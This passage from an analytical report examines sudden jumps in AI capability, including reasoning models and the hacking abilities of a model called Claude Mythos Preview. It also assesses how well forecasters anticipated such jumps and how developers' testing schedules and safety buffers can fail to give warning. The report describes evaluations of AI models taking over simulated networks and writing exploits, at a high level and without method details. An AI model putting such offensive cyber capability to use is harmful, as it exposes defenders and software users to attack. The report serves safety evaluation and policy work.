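Reasoning models are a fairly clear case of a jump caused by an idea. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. The estimate was about ninefold on a set of PhD-level science questions and roughly tenfold across three maths and science tests, equal to about ten months of ordinary progress. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

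The estimate is very uncertain. Comparing two of Anthropic's models gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, equivalent to anything from no progress to 20 months of progress. The estimate also covers subjects that suit reasoning well. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing.

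Part of the gain also came from using more compute each time someone ran the model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, it generated 10 to 20 times as much text, and the longer reasoning accounted for about half of its total gain. The extra compute makes the capability more expensive to use, which may slow a poorly funded attacker for a while.

Brown believes that scale also mattered because a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps. He thinks the same method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, and compares it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. If he is right, the years of failure before 2023 were weak evidence about whether the method would work on a stronger model. A laboratory could get some warning of the next such jump by retrying promising ideas that failed each time it trains a larger model. Outsiders could do the same with published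 ideas, though usually with weaker models.

### Claude Mythos Preview before and after 7 April

Signs of rapid progress in AI hacking were public before Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, traces the number of previously unknown software flaws found by AI. AI found the first in 2024, and for most of 2025 the reported numbers were in single or double digits. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

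Evaluators also had an early sign of the jump. The UK AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and 22 in its best attempt. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published shortly after the announcement, reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6's best attempt had matched that average two months earlier, which anyone looking only at averages would have missed.

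Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. But the simulated network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. In the first round, the model failed on a second network that simulates industrial equipment, but the later version mentioned earlier got through it only weeks afterwards.

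METR's time horizons were less useful for measuring this jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores to a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate. METR's figures are unreliable above 16 hours and its longest task takes about 30 hours, so if Todd's forecast was about right, the horizon was well beyond what METR's tests could reliably measure. He suggested watching the horizon at an 80% success rate instead, which he expected to be about six hours.

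General indices gave conflicting results. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. After outsiders converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale, the model looked roughly on trend. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index includes more programming tasks and more long tasks, which would explain the difference, but a reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data. People who tracked AI progress in general could therefore have concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

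### Seven months ahead at exploiting flaws

The best measurement of the jump in hacking ability came two months after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

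The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, which are programs that use a known flaw to do something the software's owner forbids, such as running the attacker's own code. Much of the jump came from a few newer tests on which earlier models had plenty of room to improve. One of these tests has 898 real flaws in a browser engine, the Linux operating system and other programs. Its creators estimated that an attacker could fully exploit only 60% to 70% of them, so Epoch AI treated a success rate of 65% as a perfect score. Replacing 65% with any other figure above 50% made little difference.

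The interval covers very different outcomes for the developer whose threshold was 12 months away and who needed 9 months to prepare. A jump of 3 months leaves exactly enough time, one of 7 months leaves the developer 4 months short, and one of 13 months takes the model past the threshold immediately. Even two months of analysis by specialists couldn't narrow the interval further.

Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that when Anthropic had both models try to exploit flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. A modest rise in skill could produce such a ratio on a difficult task with many steps, as explained earlier, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was ninety times better.

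### The case that the jump was overstated

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that OpenAI released it to the public in April without causing a disaster. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview, and some of the published scores were for that version, but the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a large difference in skill would barely have shown.

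The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Serious flaws disclosed across 21 large organisations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find such flaws, and OpenAI had a similar programme. The extra funding would probably have raised the count even if the models had stayed the same.

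Older models may also have been good enough to find many of these flaws. The security company AISLE claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that those models could have found the flaws themselves. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

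Firefox's security fixes are evidence for the opposite conclusion. Its developers fixed 25 security flaws in January, about 65 a month in February and March with Opus 4.6 and a new harness (the software around the model), and 423 in April, most of them found by Mythos Preview. Both the harness and the model seem to have mattered a great deal. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview probably improved less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The improvement in finding them may be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, partly because the model can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real.

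Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the claim. Finding serious flaws in every major system doesn't mean the model can combine enough of them to break in, and phones such as the iPhone are especially hard to attack. He thought there was about an even chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

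Wiblin also argued that the dispute matters less for policy than it seems, and he is right about this. If the sceptics are correct that Opus 4.6 and its rivals could already find most of these flaws, there was no great jump in April, but the dangerous capability had existed for months while most people paid no attention. Defenders would then have had even less warning than Anthropic's account implies, because the alarm came only after the capability already existed.

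### What the restricted release achieved

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, the freely shared code that most other programs depend on. IAPS noted that the partners seemed to include no major makers of the equipment that controls power stations and water plants.

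Repairs take time to reach users. In one survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed updates at least monthly, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less often. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Attackers can learn from each repair where the flaw is, so an owner who updates every quarter may be exposed for up to three months after the software's maker releases it.

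The restriction in its original form lasted nine weeks, which is shorter than one quarterly update cycle. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. From then on, defenders depended on those safeguards as well as on the repairs.

Anthropic's safeguards don't apply to other developers' models. IAPS estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind and could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, which gives roughly the same date. An organisation that began nine months of work on the day of Anthropic's announcement would have finished two or three months after that date. Without the announcement, it would probably have started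 later.

### Whether Mythos Preview was a jump in scale

Commentators who tried to explain the jump mostly pointed to the model's size. Todd inferred that Mythos Preview was about five times larger than Opus 4.6 because it cost about five times as much to use. Leaked material had also described a new tier of models above Opus. Price is only a rough guide to size, because companies can also charge more for a model that has no equal or that they can't run for many customers at once.

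If the guess is right, scale could explain most of the jump. Training a model five times larger on the same amount of text takes five times the compute, which is equivalent to about seven months of ordinary progress. Increasing the text fivefold as well, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, would take 25 times the compute and be equivalent to about 14 months. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months matches the lower figure, although its upper limit of 13 months is close to the higher one.

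Anthropic has not published the size or training compute of Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card released with the announcement, it wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It gave outside reviewers more detail and withheld the rest because the research was sensitive. This suggests that at least one new method contributed, since a company would have little reason to call a larger training budget a research advance. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that training took about 10²⁷ calculations, which would be roughly in line with the long-run trend in compute. The model could therefore be exceptionally large for Anthropic without being unusual for the industry.

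Todd found two other explanations less likely. One is that models learned general skills that make much longer tasks possible, and the other is that AI sped up Anthropic's research. The company's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt thought the figure was closer to 1.6, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The staff who built Mythos Preview also had only earlier, weaker models to work with.

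A jump caused by scale can therefore also come with little notice. Outsiders can see data centres, but they can't see when a company stops dividing its machines among many projects and puts them into one very large run. Anthropic's staff would have known, because such a run, as McGrew describes it, takes up a data centre for months. They could have prepared tests for the day it finished, but they still wouldn't have known how well the model would hack, because scaling laws don't predict that.

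A jump that comes from scale should at least be less likely to be followed immediately by another, since a company can't use several times its normal compute every two months. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's older trend. In November, METR found that Anthropic had been progressing about twice as fast since October 2025. This made it much less plausible that Mythos Preview was a single step, though that was a reasonable reading in the spring.

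### The same losses in different proportions

Both jumps cost outsiders notice in all of the ways described at the start of the report, but in very different amounts.

| How notice is lost | Reasoning models | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | About 10 months on maths and science tests, very uncertain | About 7 months at exploiting flaws, with a range from 3 to 13 |
| A faster rate | Two to three times the old rate, for at least two years | Unclear for seven months, then about double by METR's estimate for Anthropic |
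| Secrecy | 10 or 11 months between strong evidence and release | Capability announced before general release, cause still mostly secret |
| No adequate test | Help for a novice with a biological weapon | Finding unknown flaws in a program's code |

For reasoning models, the faster rate of progress had cut warning time by far more months by June 2026 than the original step up in capabilities, though secrecy mattered most at the beginning. For Mythos Preview, the step cut warning time the most, and poor tests kept people arguing about its size when they could have been preparing for it.

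The difference in secrecy came from the companies' decisions. In 2023 OpenAI had a method whose dangers were still distant and which rivals could copy within months, so it had commercial reasons to keep quiet and no obvious safety reason to speak. In 2026 Anthropic had a model whose dangers were immediate, and it published what the model could do but not how the model was built. Other developers can also give warning without revealing their methods. The drawback is that rivals learn what is possible, which seems to have been much of what they needed after o1.

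## How well forecasts have anticipated new capabilities

Progress from new ideas can come with less warning than progress from scale only if progress from scale comes with reasonable warning. Developers predict when a model will gain a particular dangerous capability by extrapolating from small models to large ones. Researchers also ask experts and skilled forecasters for dates and probabilities, and enough of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

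### From predicting text to predicting tasks

Scaling laws predict a model's average error on unseen text very accurately. For a fixed training method, the error follows a curve of the form *E* + *A*/*C*ᵇ, where *C* is training compute and *E* is the error that more compute can't remove. Developers find *E*, *A* and *b* by fitting the curve to small training runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

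A model's average error over all text is a poor guide to any one skill, though. If one word in every 100,000 depended on knowing why a virology experiment failed, a model could go from always missing these words to always getting them right with hardly any change in its average error.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that seemed to appear abruptly, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' results. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring produced much of the abruptness. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. With credit for each digit, the same improvement looks gradual.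 Partial credit helps a tester who knows which partial successes to record, but for many dangerous tasks nobody has worked out which ones matter.

Later studies measured how well researchers can predict task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used smaller models to predict how a model with 13 billion parameters would score on 30 tasks. A model's scores fluctuate between saved versions near the end of training, which probably limits the accuracy of such predictions. Some trivia tests were easier to predict than averages over many tasks.

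*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the most accurate of these methods, a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Errors that small can still remove some warning time. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, rose from 24% to about 41% during 2025, or about 1.4 points a month. At that rate, an error of 3.56 points would make a forecast date wrong by about two and a half months, and an error of 1.99 points would make it wrong by about six weeks.

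A forecasting method that needs a model's earlier scores can't provide warning until the model has some. Extrapolating from smaller models can start sooner, but it only predicts the effects of more training of a known kind. In early 2024, for example, a developer extrapolating from ordinary language models would have had no data on the effects of reasoning training. Outsiders can't make these predictions for an unreleased model unless the developer shares its results.

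### A virology test passed years early

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of AI-assisted epidemics. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

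The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Passing and enforcing such a law can take years, and anyone who believed the forecasts of when AI would match the top team would have seen little reason to hurry.

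A new method explains part of this forecasting error, because o3 was a reasoning model. Faster scaling is a poor explanation, since the training that produced the first reasoning models probably increased compute by less than 20%. But OpenAI's tests in February 2025 had found that even its older models beat the average human score on a similar set of virology questions, so many participants were probably wrong about existing models as well as about how fast new ones would arrive.

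### A laboratory trial with novices

When researchers measured practical help instead of test scores, forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three main tasks.

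About five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, with a median of 40% for the AI group, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and it tested only models from mid-2025.

The trial suggests that a model can match expert virologists on a written test while novices who use it still fail in the lab. If so, society didn't lose five years of warning when o3 passed the test earlier than forecast. A developer that uses the test score as its alarm may even have gained time, because the score would have triggered the alarm before the model became dangerous.

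After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may be right, but these forecasts again predict slow progress, and biosecurity experts had recently underestimated the pace of AI progress on the virology test by years.

### Olympiad medals and Millennium problems

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to judge because a proof is either right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

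The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Unexpectedly fast scaling also doesn't seem to be the usual reason forecasters underestimate AI progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy of an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute. This evidence is still limited. Only 38 of the 172 questions from 2022 had known answers when the institute scored them, and people who did well on these were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of long-term risk.

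The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In August and September 2025 it asked them about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems of which people had solved one. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

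OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof, which is 17 million lines long and written in the proof-checking language Lean. Independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

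An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone doesn't prove the panel wrong. Some low forecasts also reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. The 17 forecasters on a Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), gave a median of December 2035, but AI has to work alone and a journal has to publish the proof. Requirements like these make forecasts a weaker guide to warning time, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it meets them.

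Many other panellists wrongly thought that the current kind of AI couldn't do creative mathematics, and several thought that it would take an entirely new architecture. Those who gave higher chances often cited a remark by DeepMind's chief executive in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He turned out to mean Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI solved 20 months after the remark. His remark gave the public a useful warning, but it came from a company with an interest in sounding impressive, and many panellists ignored or dismissed it.

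### What a trend line would have predicted

The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was also on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He says his forecast was too low because he assumed a rate of progress about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

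His second reason suggests using log odds, the measure that Erdil and Sevilla applied to benchmark records. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% in the year to December 2025. If its log odds had kept rising at the same rate for another nine months, the score would have reached about 91%. The actual score was 94%, so on this measure the rise in 2026 was hardly a surprise.

But nearly four fifths of that year's rise in log odds came with o3's first results in December 2024, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Someone who treated that jump as a one-off and extrapolated only from later progress would have predicted 55%. The trend was a good warning only for people who assumed that developers would keep finding improvements as large as reasoning models.

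### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 forecasters predicted results for the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and reached most of them through its social media posts and newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
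|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Forecasters were furthest off on hacking, the test closest to a dangerous capability. Judging by the few dozen explanations they gave, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might bring scrutiny, neither of which involves a new method.

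The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and similar weapons to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did so in July, as a precaution. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, and Active Site's trial suggests that doubt may have been correct, even though they misjudged what OpenAI would do.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress, as with the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario puts 12 months away arrives after 16, so a developer who planned by it would have four extra months to prepare, whereas one who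 relied on the expert panel's FrontierMath forecast would have been more than three years late.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, about which they were very uncertain, was that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If they were right, larger training runs did not cause the surprises of 2025.

The number of misses overstates how much independent evidence there is. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all require the kind of work that reinforcement learning is well suited to, so the misses on them may be one surprise counted several times. Surprises also get more attention than accurate forecasts. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by 2026.

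### A forecast overtaken during the survey

In April and May 2026, the expert panel and a group of superforecasters predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

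Anthropic had announced that model on 7 April, so it existed before the first panellist answered. Most of the progress the panellists expected over eight months had already happened but had not yet been measured. Even a perfect forecast of future progress would have given the wrong date if it started from the 1.5-hour record.

The median expert also expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Mythos Preview is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, closing that gap would take about six or nine months, although METR measured those doubling times at a 50% success rate.

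### The chance of six years' progress in two

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study by METR, surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. At three times the earlier pace, a capability 12 months away would arrive in four months.

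Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They thought improvements made after the main training were the most likely to speed up, so they expected any sudden loss of warning time to come mostly from better methods.

The groups' forecasts were closer when they were asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. They still disagreed about the consequences. Even without assuming an acceleration, the experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. METR called the results suggestive at most, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

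The doubled pace that METR later found at Anthropic and the threefold acceleration in the question are measured from different baselines. The pilot compared future progress with progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already improving faster. On Epoch AI's index, the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. A further 1.9-fold increase, as METR measured at Anthropic, would bring it to about 3.5 times the rate before April 2024. The 1.4-fold increase that METR found when it included other developers would bring it to about 2.6 times.

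These multiples are rough, because index points may not track effective compute and the earlier rate covers only the period since late 2021. The pace would also have to last two years to count.

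## How often developers test, and what a jump does to the safety margin

Forecasts have missed some capabilities by years, so developers can't rely on them to decide when stronger safeguards are due. Instead, they follow written policies that specify when to test their models. The warning a policy gives depends on how much progress can happen between tests and how far the alarm threshold is set below the dangerous level.

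### Testing rules since 2023

Three leading developers have rewritten their rules several times. Anthropic's later rules appear in versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the more recent rules of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Date | Developer | When the rule calls for tests or a risk assessment |
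|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (draft) | When effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | After every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or 6 months of improvements made after training |
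| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Regularly, with alert thresholds that flag a dangerous level before the next tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | For every frontier model it plans to release, and for some systems it uses only internally |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | For the first release of a new frontier model, and for later versions that are materially better |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months |
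| July 2026 | Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus separate analyses of much more capable models |

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as its latest. In August 2026, OpenAI was still judging models by its April 2025 framework but promised to revise it.

The early rules required tests after fixed amounts of time or progress, while the later ones depend more on releases and the company's judgement. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) gives one reason for the shift. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

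OpenAI's December 2023 draft framework (OpenAI, 2023) is the only one in the table that lists new ideas as a reason to test. The rule would have required tests about nine months before the release of o1-preview if OpenAI had applied it to the early results of reasoning training. But OpenAI's staff were still arguing about those results, so it wasn't obvious that reasoning training was a major breakthrough. Such a rule gives early warning only if somebody recognises the breakthrough early.

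Testing every model before release avoids that problem, because the test happens regardless of what made the model better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) takes this approach, and the company says it will publish its findings with each frontier release. But the test comes at the end of development, when there may be little time left to prepare.

Some smaller developers have kept fixed intervals. The South Korean company Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft checks its most capable models at least every six months for improvements made after training. The coding company Magic committed to running a full set of dangerous-capability tests only after a model scored above 50% on a programming benchmark. After a large jump, the first model to pass that mark could already be dangerous, although Magic promised to stop development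 if its tests weren't ready.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold safety buffer. Its tests were meant to give warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous.

How long a buffer lasts depends on the rate of progress. Anthropic's current policy explains doubled progress with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 of a year, or 9.8 months, and a fourfold buffer lasts 7.6 months. At the fifteenfold rate used earlier in this report, they last 7.9 and 6.1 months.

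The developer may not get all of this time, because a model can pass the alarm level the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The table shows the minimum warning a sixfold buffer would give if progress were steady and test results were immediate. The 225-fold row represents fifteenfold growth at twice the pace (15 × 15 = 225).

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Length of the buffer | Least notice, testing every 3 months | Least notice, testing every 6 months or after a fourfold rise |
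|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 15-fold | 7.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 225-fold | 4.0 months | 1.0 month | 0.9 months |

At the two slower rates, testing every six months instead of every three removes three months of guaranteed notice. Testing also takes time, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for it. The last column combines the newer schedule with the older buffer. This is a generous assumption, because the newer policy relied on informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next tests.

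Even without a new idea, none of these figures reaches the nine months that safeguards take in the earlier example. A sixfold buffer covers the gap between tests, but not the additional time needed to build safeguards from scratch. A developer that relies on it has to start much of that work before the alarm goes off.

Google DeepMind calls the test result that raises the alarm an alert threshold. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its hacking levels without reaching the level itself. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, which is how a buffer should work. Its February 2025 framework also allowed it to test more often or adjust the alert threshold if faster progress made the buffer too small. That would help with a trend break once the company noticed it, but a single large step might come too quickly for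 any adjustment.

### A tenfold idea

Suppose a developer finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten, about the estimated gain from o1's reasoning training. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the method equals 12.6 months of progress.

If the developer has a fourfold buffer and its best model is just below the alarm level, that model has about a quarter of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. The new method takes the next model to 2.5 times the threshold, five months of ordinary progress beyond it. With a sixfold buffer, the next model reaches about 1.7 times the threshold, or 2.8 months beyond it. In both cases, the first model to set off the alarm is already dangerous.

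The buffer still reduces the chance of having no notice. Without one, a tenfold idea would take a model past the threshold with no warning if it arrived in the 12.6 months before the model would otherwise have reached the threshold. With a sixfold buffer and constant testing, this could happen only if the idea arrived in the 2.8 months before the model would otherwise have reached the alarm level. If the idea arrived later, the alarm would already have gone off, but the developer would lose whatever notice remained.

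A buffer large enough to protect the whole response time can be calculated. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, tests happen every *i* months and take *t* months, safeguards take *r* months, and the developer wants to allow for an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of *J*, the buffer has to be

*J* × *g*^((*i* + *t* + *r*)/12)

With tests every six months, a month to complete them and nine months to build safeguards, a developer that ignores jumps (*J* = 1) needs a 19-fold buffer at ninefold growth and a 37-fold buffer at fifteenfold growth. Allowing for one tenfold idea raises these buffers to about 190-fold and 370-fold. If no such idea appeared, the alarm would go off more than two years before the danger. Testing every three months would reduce the 370-fold buffer only to about 190-fold.

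No developer has shown that it can build such a test. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish even the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict buffers. It saw little danger in this because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though OpenAI had released o1-preview a month earlier. Anthropic said that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

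A very wide buffer would also be expensive. A company would have to start work on safeguards because of weak signs in a model with less than 1% of the effective compute needed, and many of those signs would be false alarms. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve large jumps by widening the buffer alone.

### Testing during training

Tests during a training run can recover some of the lost warning time. Suppose the last model was just below the alarm level of a fourfold buffer, and the next model uses the tenfold method with the same amount of compute. If capability depended only on the compute used so far, the new model would reach the alarm level after 10% of the run and the threshold after 40%. In a 120-day run, that would be day 12 and day 48.

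A developer that tested on day 12 would have 36 days' notice, and could get more by stopping the run. Anthropic's 2025 policy described a similar pause for cases where its security wasn't yet good enough. The company would compare a model in training with an existing model that required stronger security, and pause training if the new one was at least as capable.

Testing a model partway through training works less well for ideas that take effect late. A partly trained model may not follow instructions or use tools well enough for testers to see what it can do. Reasoning training also comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the new method is a short final stage of training, there may be only days between its first effect and its full effect. Changes to the harness may not need a training run.

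### Detecting a jump too late to prepare

A developer that tests every new model before using it should detect even a very large jump in capabilities. But such a jump eliminates the months that a buffer was supposed to provide for building safeguards, so detection protects people only if the developer can keep the model contained until the safeguards are ready.

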